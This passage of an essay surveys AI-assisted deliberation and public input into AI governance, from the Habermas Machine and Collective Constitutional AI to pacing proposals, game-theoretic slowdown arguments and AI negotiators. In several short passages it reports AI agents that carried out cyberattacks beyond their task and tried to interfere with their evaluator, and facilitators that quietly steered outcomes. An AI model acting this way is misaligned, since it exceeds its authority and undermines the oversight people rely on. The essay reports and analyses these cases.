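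Low and colleagues conclude that statements can't be both widely representative and easy to act on. This is plausible, because naming a deadline or a responsible official gives people something to object to, and the European citizens' panel had the same trouble without any AI. But their evidence is too limited to establish this. When comparing how well statements represented people, one judge favoured the specific statements in only 26 per cent of comparisons, while the other favoured them in 87 per cent, nearly as often as Habermolt's own. The comparison covered ten deliberations, and no users judged the statements.

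The last stage is revision. Users can edit everything their agent has written, and the site emails them each week about the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Of 91 users whose agents the site hosted and who had submitted an opinion, 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been content. But correcting a mistake in the agent's notes also changes only what the agent does in future, so the user must find each earlier opinion that contains the mistake, which is more work the more active the agent has been.

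### Agreement and accuracy

A group can agree on a statement that is wrong. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and its designers acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

Mediators can also be designed to help groups find the truth, and there is now some evidence that this works. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision with a correct answer. Everyone saw some facts about the candidates, but each member also had private facts, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate. The group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew. Groups often fail at this because they spend their time discussing facts that everybody already has.

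An AI facilitator read the chat and scored from 0 to 100 how helpful each of three messages would be: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and an argument against the emerging favourite. It sent the highest-scoring message if the score was above 70. It was not told which candidate was right. Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) unanimously chose the correct candidate. With a facilitator addressing the whole group, 26 of 46 did (56.5 per cent), and the figure was the same when each member had a private facilitator instead. Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one.

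This is a large effect, though with so few groups its size is uncertain. It also mixes accuracy with agreement, because a group with two right answers and one wrong answer counted as a failure. The facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous, so some of the gain may have come from persuading a last dissenter. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an earlier experiment, gives another reason for caution. An AI facilitator increased the amount of information that groups shared and was better than a human facilitator at drawing it out, but the paper stresses that performance depends more on how a group uses information than on how much it shares.

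Decisions about advanced AI resemble the hiring task in that the relevant knowledge is scattered among developers, security officials and outside researchers. But the three people in each group in that task had the same goal and shared a bonus for getting it right. A developer with an embarrassing test result has a reason to withhold it, and a facilitator's polite prompting won't remove that reason.

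*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several critics who object to seeking agreement at all. Volpe argues that Habermas himself never wanted deliberation organised around the goal of consensus, and that a system built to maximise consensus may undermine people's freedom to reason together. Oleart and Palomo Hernández think such tools take the politics out of political questions, much as critics of citizens' assemblies complain that assemblies bypass parties and unions. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can report a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it fairly describes where everyone stands. That is a good answer if organisers present the statement as a description, but a weaker one if a minister quotes it as what the public wants.

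### Whose values, and who does the steering

AI mediators and representatives both run on language models, which are biased. Anthis and colleagues cite research showing that frontier models reflect a relatively narrow set of human values, and that agents assigned opposing political positions drift towards the model's default views as they debate. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, add that models are biased towards Western values and that their summaries often underrepresent minority viewpoints. The essay on the Habermas Machine raises the worry that a model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English, which would in effect make their votes less reliable.

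The best reply is that designers can measure these biases and train against some of them. The Habermas Machine's vote-predicting model was small and old, but it outperformed a much larger general model because it had learned from real participants' preferences. Tessler and colleagues also checked whether groups had moved towards positions that the machine's statements favoured, and found no sign of it. Users have less protection with an AI representative, which writes their opinions for them, than with a mediator, where they write their own opinions and can reject a slanted draft.

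AI facilitators can bias a group by accident, but someone could also use them to steer it on purpose. In the charity experiment, AI facilitators shifted the share of real money that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points, although nobody had told them to favour any charity. Overall agreement did not change. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators influenced the outcome, so they were badly placed to notice that influence.

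*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) traced a bias in xAI's model Grok to a single guideline. The contextual claims Grok generated about abortion were biased towards the pro-life side. The researchers removed its guidelines one at a time and found that, without that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant. Changing one instruction could therefore bias what a very large number of people read, with hardly any of them knowing.

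Human facilitators also steer groups, but nobody can rerun a meeting to test how one of the facilitator's assumptions affected it. Auditors can rerun an AI mediator with one sentence removed from its instructions, provided that they can see the instructions and test the model. An organiser could publish the instructions, run the same opinions through several models and compare the statements they produce. These checks need no new science, only someone with the authority to insist on them. They matter most when the group is discussing AI, because the company that supplies the mediator may be one of the companies whose future is under discussion.

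### What people lose by delegating

Deliberation is supposed to change the people who do it. The voters who spent a weekend in Texas with James Fishkin came away disliking the other party less, and an AI agent can't have that experience on its owner's behalf. Enríquez and colleagues argue that these benefits require human engagement and would be lost if the slow work of understanding other people were cut short. They want AI to summarise, translate and moderate but not to stand in for citizens. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. This argument also counts somewhat against AI mediators, since the Habermas Machine's users never met each other.

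The evidence doesn't settle how much people lose by delegating. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants changed their own budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average after direct discussion and by 13.9 after sending a representative. The difference is statistically significant but small. It is limited evidence for delegation, though, because the interview alone may have made people reconsider, and some people change their answers whenever a researcher asks twice. A changed budget also isn't necessarily better informed. Low and colleagues leave open whether delegation can transform people's views, and note that their platform can't measure this.

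A reasonable argument for AI representatives is that governments and companies already make thousands of decisions with no public input. Most people will never deliberate about the security rules for a data centre, and a representative might at least put their concerns to those who do. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also join discussions that are too technical for most people or that depend on confidential information. Their experiment tested neither use, and agents in confidential discussions would be hard to supervise because the people they represent could not read what the agents had said.

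Voters already delegate to members of parliament, and few check what theirs says in committee. But journalists and rival politicians do some of the checking, and voters can act on the findings at the next election. An AI representative has no rivals watching it, and on Habermolt more than nine in ten users never corrected theirs.

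## AI companies' experiments with public input

An AI company that consults the public about its own model can act on the answer without anyone else's permission, and it can train a new version within months. If public advice goes unused mainly because it reaches people without the power to act, company consultations should have their advice used much more often than citizens' assemblies do.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

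The most thorough attempt was Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). It built on Anthropic's existing method of training a model on written principles, which the company calls a constitution. A grader model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. A second model learns from many such choices to score answers, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that score well. CIP chose the method because ordinary people can read the principles and help draft them.

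A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to reflect the American population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI, because others had submitted confused or irrelevant statements in pilots. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, the software used in Taiwan's Uber consultation.

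CIP's moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything that training could not implement, which left 275 statements. One proposal they cut would have kept AI away from people with criminal records. Cutting it was understandable, since a principle about a chatbot's answers cannot control who uses it, but the process therefore excluded views about who should have the technology.

Polis divided the participants into two groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by their support in both. They worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, because they knew that training worked with a constitution of roughly that size. The standard for public agreement therefore depended on the length of Anthropic's existing constitution. The cut-off was a score of 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85 per cent support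 in each group.

Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The result was 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's version.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that this is a kind of majority rule. Polis's scoring softens it somewhat by giving each group a near-veto, but the constitution then omits disagreements instead of settling them. For example, the researchers left out one statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because neither won over both groups.

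### What the public wanted

About half the ideas in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and its principles more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints both lists. The company's list includes four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer cultures and three about not posing as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. The public's list has nothing on professional advice, but it includes principles favoring answers that are creative, convenient and "least scary".

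The lists also differ on the dangers of advanced AI. Nearly all of Anthropic's last 15 principles concern threats to humanity, caution, or an AI system's desire for things such as power and self-preservation. The public's list has only two or three comparable entries, such as choosing the response least likely to "control, rule, or lead humans". These counts exaggerate the difference, because Anthropic's list contains repetition and the researchers had removed repetition from the public's. Still, a company that trained a model only on the public's list would have covered these dangers less thoroughly.

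The participants' answers are not enough to conclude that the public doesn't care about losing control of AI. The organisers asked people to "help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot" and gave them no expert briefing or chance to discuss the issues. Participants mostly voted on one-line statements, so their answers are closer to a good opinion poll than to a considered judgement.

As is usual with Polis, participants also never had to choose between principles. One of the 75 principles favours conversation "without filter" and another favours the least harmful answer, and the two will sometimes conflict. The researchers acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. These trade-offs are most of the difficulty when a chatbot handles medical questions or requests about weapons.

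### What changed in the model

Anthropic trained two fairly small models that differed only in their constitution, which makes this one of the better-controlled tests of public input anywhere.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
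| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The test scores are nearly identical. The ratings come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the better answer. They work like chess ratings, so a 22-point gap means raters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53 per cent of the time. The paper calls the difference in harmlessness barely statistically significant, while Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference. The paper's table also labels the measure "harmfulness", which would reverse the result. It seems best not to read much into the difference in harmlessness.

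The clearest improvement was a reduction in social bias. The researchers asked each model questions about people without giving it enough information to answer, and measured how often it relied on a stereotype. The public's model did so less often in all nine categories, which included disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the difference as clear but small. The improvement on disability makes sense given what the public had asked for.

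When the researchers gave both models questions from national opinion surveys, the model with the public's constitution gave answers 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of real Americans than the other model did, across the political spectrum. It declined to give an opinion more often, probably because the public had asked for impartiality. People may want a chatbot to behave differently from themselves, so resemblance to the public is a poor measure of whether a company has followed the public's wishes.

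Nobody directly measured whether the model followed its 75 principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. Anthropic also admits that it was probably a mistake to use the same training prompts for both models, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts.

Engineers made other choices that affected the result. Early versions of both models were trained so heavily toward harmlessness that they could answer "hey" with an apology for their previous responses, until the team reduced the weight of the harmlessness data. Participants did not vote on that weight, so their control of the text gave them only partial control of the model.

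Anthropic published the results in October 2023. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research, encouraging respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used in its products. That took about five months, much less time than Ireland or France needed to act on their assemblies' recommendations. But the company added just one principle out of 75 and chose which one to add.

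### OpenAI, Meta and 81,000 interviews

OpenAI announced its Democratic Inputs to AI programme the same year. It funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for consulting people about AI. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore criticises the programme for falling far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. She is a political theorist who advised the programme, so she has some inside knowledge, but she also designs citizens' assemblies and wants many more of them.

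The programme led OpenAI to form a small team to work on what it called collective alignment. In 2025 the company asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge how its models should respond, and compared their views with the Model Spec, its equivalent of Anthropic's constitution. It reported changing some passages where participants disagreed with the document. As at Anthropic, the company decided which disagreements deserved a change.

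Meta's Community Forums involved more deliberation. In 2022 the company worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. They met online in small groups to discuss harassment in Meta's virtual-reality services. Two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, each had over 1,000 participants and covered generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep people's data.

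Landemore takes the forums as proof that deliberation can work on a large scale, but she names no product that Meta changed as a result. Meta may have changed something, but she would probably have mentioned a visible change in an article urging the company to run the forums again. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, writes that Meta's work with Stanford has grown into a consortium of several companies. Rose, who held a policy role at Meta, says of early public-input efforts in general that people saw many of them as "nice to have" and easily kept them apart from core governance.

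Anthropic ran the largest exercise, and the one least like an assembly, in 2025. An AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, how they used AI and what they hoped it would do for them. Landemore says this took one week. Human interviewers could not have worked nearly that fast.

But the interviewees were all customers of the company, so people who avoid AI or can't afford it were left out. They also discussed only their own hopes, and only with a machine, so nobody had to answer a person who wanted something else. As with market research, a company could learn a good deal from such interviews about what to build next.

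CIP's Global Dialogues reach beyond any one company's users. The project regularly asks about a thousand people at a time, from dozens of countries, what they expect and fear from AI. Repeating the exercise lets researchers see how opinions change. However, CIP doesn't train frontier models, so its findings have an effect only if a developer or government uses them.

### Who wrote the constitution of January 2026

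In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document. Landemore objects that a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, but none from the model's tens of millions of users.

The acknowledgements in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* largely support her claim. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it. Three other colleagues made major contributions, more than 30 gave feedback, and several Claude models commented and supplied some first drafts. The document also thanks 17 outside commenters by name, including a law professor, a Catholic bishop, and two of Forethought's writers, William MacAskill and Owen Cotton-Barratt. It mentions no public process, although the colleagues who gave feedback include three of the researchers behind Collective Constitutional AI, who had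 experience running one.

Anthropic's announcement explains why the document's form changed but not why the company left the public out. The company now believes that models behave better in unfamiliar situations if they understand the reasons for a rule, so it replaced a list with a document that argues and explains. The document is written primarily for Claude and puts precision ahead of accessibility for human readers. Anthropic says it will probably keep consulting experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology, and it hopes an outside community will develop to criticise documents of this kind.

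The new form makes the 2023 method harder to use, because people can't vote on a long chain of reasoning as easily as on Polis's short statements. But Anthropic could have put particular questions to an assembly, such as whether Claude should rank accepting human correction above acting ethically, and whether Claude may refuse orders even from Anthropic. The document's answer to both is yes, though the first holds at least for now. Members of the public could understand either question after a weekend's briefing, and they might well disagree with the answers.

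Joe Carlsmith, one of the document's two main writers, gave a fuller defence in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He agreed that "a very small number of people" write such documents. He welcomed input from experts and the public, but thought elected government was the best source of democratic authority because it is far more tested than a focus group. He added that even a decision by American voters would leave out most of the people affected, who live elsewhere.

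This is a good argument about authority, since a thousand people a company recruits through a survey firm have no mandate from anyone, however well they match the census. It is a weaker argument for leaving them out, because a company can consult people while it waits for a legislature to act, and until then its own staff decide. Carlsmith doesn't defend that situation, and called hurried choices based on thin and often non-public evidence "not remotely acceptable" as a way to form the values of such powerful systems.

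He also sees publication as a limited check on the company. If Anthropic rewrote the constitution so that Claude simply obeyed the chief executive, people could protest, provided the company told them about the change. At present they could do little else. thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that the constitution doesn't specify who is in charge of changing it or who must approve a change.

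### Why companies stop at the model's behaviour

Anthropic's 2023 experiment showed that engineers can train a small model on short, popular statements without making it less capable. It did not show that the public would handle hard conflicts well, or that the model would follow the public's decisions. Landemore therefore overstates the result when she argues that Anthropic has already proved that public input works and lacks "the will to use it". She is partly right, though, because a company that can interview 81,000 people in a week can't claim that consultation is too difficult.

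Even the fall in bias is limited evidence in favor of a public process, because anybody could have written a principle about disability. The participants did ask for something the company had left out, which is a real benefit of consulting more people and takes few resources to obtain.

A lack of will also doesn't fully explain which subjects the companies chose. They asked about manners, bias, harassment and data, and a company can change its policies on all of these without falling behind its competitors. Landemore cites no case in which a public process changed a decision about a release, a pause or a safety threshold, although one would have greatly strengthened her appeal. "Collective Constitutional AI" says that its work does not cover companies' organisational or governance decisions, and raises the concern that it could distract people from them.

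Competition probably partly explains why companies ask the public only about how AI should behave, and not about whether to slow down. Anthropic states in Claude's constitution that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. A company that holds this view but expects its rivals to continue has little reason to ask the public about slowing down, because it might be embarrassed by being unable to honour the answer.

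But companies still make some decisions about risk themselves. A developer chooses which test results should stop it from releasing a model, and how much danger to bystanders it will accept in return for a useful product. Without needing its rivals' consent, it could put either question to a well-briefed assembly and promise in advance to follow the answer or explain publicly why not. A strict answer might reduce its sales, so few developers may volunteer.

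*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes using federal purchasing to get AI companies to adopt public input, rather than relying on them to volunteer. After three months of briefings, a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years and select three constitutions for AI models. To sell a model to the federal government under the contracts covered, a company would have to train it on one of the three. Companies could refuse, but Frazier expects few to give up the business.

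The plan would give public input some force it has so far lacked, and the council's choices would stand even if an executive lost interest. Much would still depend on who writes the briefings and candidate constitutions, and frontier developers would contribute to both. The council could decide how models sold to the government must behave, but not when companies train new ones.

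## Proposals to help rivals slow down together: a global assembly, negotiation tools and inspection

Competition discourages AI companies from asking the public whether to slow down, but in September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his company and its rivals must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he came to this view because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time well.

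His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's, to check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed pacing and made the same promise about evaluators.

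Elon Musk, whose company also builds frontier models, endorsed the idea too. But he said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did this would still be racing, but its progress would be harder for outsiders to see.

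The later steps are harder. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break competition law, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks the American government could already require American companies to pace themselves, with almost no preparation. A commenter on its blog replied that no law gives anyone that power, and that passing one would take too long. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

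More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have also signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop the means to slow down, though not asking for a slowdown itself. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Many of the people building advanced AI evidently want the option to slow down. But slowing down alone remains risky, and Amodei insists that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies.

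### A stag hunt with several hunters

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) describes a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. Companies' and officials' main argument against binding rules is that China would win if America slowed down. Ending the race between the two countries would therefore take away the companies' best excuse for racing each other.

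Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting whatever the others do. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so she leaves only if she doubts that the others will stay. In the AI version, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make advanced AI safe, and the hare is the lead that a company or country gets by racing on.

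A made-up example shows how confident each party must be that the others will slow down. Suppose slowing down is worth 4 to each party if everyone does it and 0 if anyone else races, while racing is worth 3 whatever the others do. If p is the chance that all the others slow down, slowing down is worth 4p on average. That is more than 3 only if p is above 75 per cent.

That is a demanding standard when there are several rivals. If a developer has five, and each is independently 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all five do is about 59 per cent. The developer should therefore race, even though it would prefer the slowdown and trusts each rival quite a lot. Slowing down would make sense only if each rival were at least about 94 per cent likely to hold back. The rivals can make the same calculation, so they will expect the developer to race, which gives them a reason to race as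 well.

The calculation is too pessimistic if the rivals' choices are linked. A law binding every American developer would make them much more likely to hold back together, so a Chinese company would have one large doubt about America instead of a smaller doubt about each developer. This is a reason to rely partly on legislation, even if every chief executive is sincere about holding back.

Inspection would raise each party's confidence in the others. It would also reduce the harm from misplaced trust, because a developer that learned early of a rival's cheating could start racing again. Suppose slowing down while somebody else races were therefore worth 2 instead of 0. Slowing down would then be worth 4p + 2(1 − p), which is more than 3 whenever p is above 50 per cent. The developer with five fairly reliable rivals, for whom p is 59 per cent, should now slow down, even if none of the rivals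 has become more trustworthy.

Landemore and Tang say that assurance needs both verification and a witness whom all parties believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would see a great deal. But the companies would hire them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has limited reason to trust them, and a rival government has less. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, includes a version in which a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. A shared auditor would be harder for one company to capture. But the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept an auditor chosen by American companies, so Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of companies and governments.

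### If the game is a prisoner's dilemma

All this assumes that a racer gains nothing extra when the others hold back. Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 5, because the racer gets the customers or the military advantage to itself.

| Choice | Everyone else slows down | Somebody else races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 3 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |

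In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing whether or not its rivals slow down, so confidence that they will slow down gives it no reason to do the same. That confidence may even backfire, because a party gains the most from racing when its rivals have stopped. Even perfect inspectors and a witness trusted by everyone would not save the agreement if they only reported what the parties did.

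Inspectors could save the agreement if their reports of cheating led to a penalty. For example, the other parties could threaten to resume racing as soon as they caught a cheater. The cheater's payoff would then fall from 5 to 3. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth 5 − 2d on average, which is less than the 4 from complying once d is above one-half. The ozone treaty used trade limits to discourage countries from staying out. An AI slowdown would also need a threat, which would be credible only if the other parties could catch up after starting late.

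Which game the parties are playing depends largely on how likely they think a disaster is. Landemore and Tang write that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. Suppose a lead is worth 5 if nothing goes wrong and nothing if there is a disaster. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 40 per cent values the lead at 3 and would rather have the slowdown. If it puts the chance at 5 per cent, the lead is worth 4.75 and it would rather cheat. Washington and Beijing may differ in this way, in which case only one of them would prefer the shared slowdown, as players in a stag hunt do. A forecast that both governments trusted could change which game they are playing, as well as how well they play it.

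The stag hunt may be too hopeful a picture. In a pure stag hunt, nobody gains by tricking the others into holding back, so the promises of September 2026 should have been fairly easy to believe. The demand for inspectors suggests people suspect that someone who kept racing while others held back would gain. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, which makes sense if he thinks a lead is very valuable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence induces others to race. A call for restraint from a company that is still racing is not very reassuring, even if it is sincere.

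### A world constitution in three stages

In August 2026, a month before the essay with Tang, Landemore had set out how the world's population might be consulted about AI. She would prefer to hold deliberations in person, in as many countries as possible, that ended in a global citizens' assembly. Because there may not be time, she proposes to start with something quicker and add the rest in stages:

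1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. Within months, models would turn the answers into a short draft of principles with broad support.
2. People would discuss the draft with each other online in real time, with AI facilitators. They could replace parts of the text and correct the reasons the models had given for it.
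3. Local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly. It could ratify, amend or replace the earlier versions.

The result would be a kind of constitution for AI, an idea Landemore credits to Michiel Bakker, one of the researchers behind the Habermas Machine. The world would have a first draft if advanced AI arrives soon, and if it takes longer, the slower stages can follow before anyone treats that draft as settled. Planning in stages is sensible when nobody knows how much time there is, and few of the older assemblies did anything like it.

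The first stage depends on how many people the companies can reach. By Landemore's figures, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, Meta AI has about as many, and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million. No government or broadcaster has ever been in two-way contact with so many people. But none of the three services operates in mainland China, so Chinese companies would have to run the same consultation there, and people might not feel free to answer honestly. That would be a serious gap in a process meant to help America and China trust each other.

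Landemore acknowledges several other weaknesses, including that chatbot users aren't a fair sample of humanity, which would limit the first draft's legitimacy. She answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of throwing the documents away. That is true, but the correction often took more than a century, and the first draft is meant for a world that is short of time.

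The models that summarise the answers would add biases of their own. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with people surveyed in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or more individualistic than those of any society. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* cautions that language models alone can't represent humanity's interests, because of the limits of their training data. Landemore proposes reporting the first stage's results by region, so that a Western preference for privacy and precaution, for example, would not hide the greater emphasis on development in India and much of Africa.

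Outsiders would also struggle to check how a model had turned millions of answers into a page of principles. If one model wrote the only draft, the only record would come from the company that built it, which has an interest in the outcome. Landemore suggests that several models could debate the text, leaving a record of the positions raised and dropped. A few companies would still control all the models. She relies mainly on the later stages to fix this, because people would then have to give reasons that others could judge.

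Another difficulty is that the first-stage questions are about what AI is for. Before anyone could use the answers to set a pace, someone would have to ask people how long they would wait for AI's benefits in return for a given amount of safety. That question is harder to ask through a chatbot, and people would need to know something about the risks before their answers meant much.

The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. She expects that countries refusing to take part would damage their reputations, be excluded from joint safety research, and have worse access to chips and computing power. But somebody would have to impose these penalties, and nobody is in a position to cut off the United States,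 which has much of the influence over the chip supply. China already faces restrictions. Frazier's plan for an American council is narrower, but federal contracts would back it.

The assembly would also need organised support. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* favours lasting groups over assemblies chosen by lot. By that reasoning, the employees who signed the letter may be more useful to a slowdown than a global assembly, because they already know each other and the companies would find it hard to replace them.

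### Which decisions suit an assembly

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a blog post by a supporter of such assemblies, argues that they shouldn't decide everything and separates the tasks that people often group together as AI governance.

Assemblies are well suited to setting values, including how much risk a society will accept in pursuit of its goals, because this requires judgement about common purposes more than technical skill and can be done slowly. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed and specialist knowledge, and where sharing the details with a large group of strangers could be dangerous.

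Emergencies fall in between, because officials have to act fast but the public has a right to limit what they may do. The post's solution is to convene an assembly beforehand to set the limits of emergency powers, so that officials can move quickly within them. Afterwards, an assembly could review whether the officials had acted legitimately.

The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents show how this might work. According to Outlook India, the agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to target and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. An assembly of randomly chosen people would have been little help in working out why, but it could have decided in advance whether such an incident should oblige a company to stop training similar models, and who could order this. Months later, it could have judged whether the company had told the public enough.

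This division of labour is persuasive, and it weakens the case for using an assembly as a witness. Whether a developer is keeping to an agreed pace is mostly a technical question, and much of the evidence is secret, so the assembly's members would have to depend on inspectors. The members could help choose the inspectors, question them in public and decide how serious a breach was. This might make the inspectors' findings more credible to people who distrust both companies and governments.

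### The UN dialogue and the Citizens' Track

Campaigners launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in New York in September 2024, alongside a UN summit, with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. Patel and Wilson (2025), who both help to run the assembly, describe the launch in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*. The assembly began with climate change and was due to start deliberating about AI in early 2026.

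Patel and Wilson pay unusual attention to whether people in power will act on an assembly's conclusions. They write that most experiments in public deliberation on AI have lacked a strategy for dealing with those people. The first recommendation in the options paper behind their project was "institutional docking", which means attaching the assembly to an institution. The paper also recommended links with social movements, which critics of assemblies would approve of.

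The obvious forum for a global assembly to feed into is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the subject. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by about 30 organisations, including the Global Citizens' Assembly, aims to make public deliberation central to international AI governance. In July 2026 it launched a white paper, took part in events in Geneva, and published recommendations on how the next Dialogue could include citizens. It scheduled workshops for September, online and in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

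Two years after the launch in New York, the campaign was still asking for a place in the Dialogue and preparing guidance for local meetings. Both are reasonable, and a toolkit could let many communities hold assemblies cheaply. But the Dialogue can't order a developer to stop a training run. Even if the UN accepted every recommendation, citizens would be advising a mostly advisory body. Landemore's first stage could produce a draft much sooner because it needs only a few companies to cooperate, though these are the same companies whose pace is in question.

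### Negotiating through AI delegates

Citizens might say what they want from a slowdown, but the rivals would still have to agree on its terms. They might disagree about how long the slowdown should last, which training runs it should cover, and what should happen to a company that was ahead when it started. Forethought's sketches of coordination technology describe how AI could help rivals negotiate.

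Each party would have an AI delegate, similar to the AI representatives that researchers have tried in deliberation, except that it bargains for its owner. The delegate reads background documents and asks its owner questions to learn what matters most. It then talks to the other delegates through a neutral AI mediator, and checks with its owner when it isn't sure what they would want on an important point. The mediator receives private information from every side without passing it on, looks for deals that all sides would like, and proposes them. Each owner gets a draft agreement with an explanation of the trade-offs and why it would be difficult to get more.

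Negotiators often miss a good deal because revealing what they really need would weaken their position. A trustworthy mediator could find terms they would all accept without revealing those needs to the other parties. Forethought admits that this can't work perfectly, since mathematical results show that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator.

Suppose one developer could accept a pause of up to six months, while its rival wants at least four. If both tell the truth and the mediator picks the midpoint, they pause for five months. The first developer can shorten the pause to 4.25 months by claiming that its limit is 4.5. But if the rival also exaggerates and demands at least five months, the mediator sees no overlap and there is no deal, although both would have accepted anything from four months to six. Forethought aims to make lying rarely worthwhile, or at least to make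 it hard for a party to know when lying would help.

Forethought also sketches an AI arbitrator to settle disputes about an agreement. It would confirm with the parties what the contract means, gather records, interview each side, and simulate a debate on points where reasonable people would differ, then give a decision with its reasons. A party could pay a small fee to have the system review the case again, or a larger one to bring in human auditors, and could eventually go to court.

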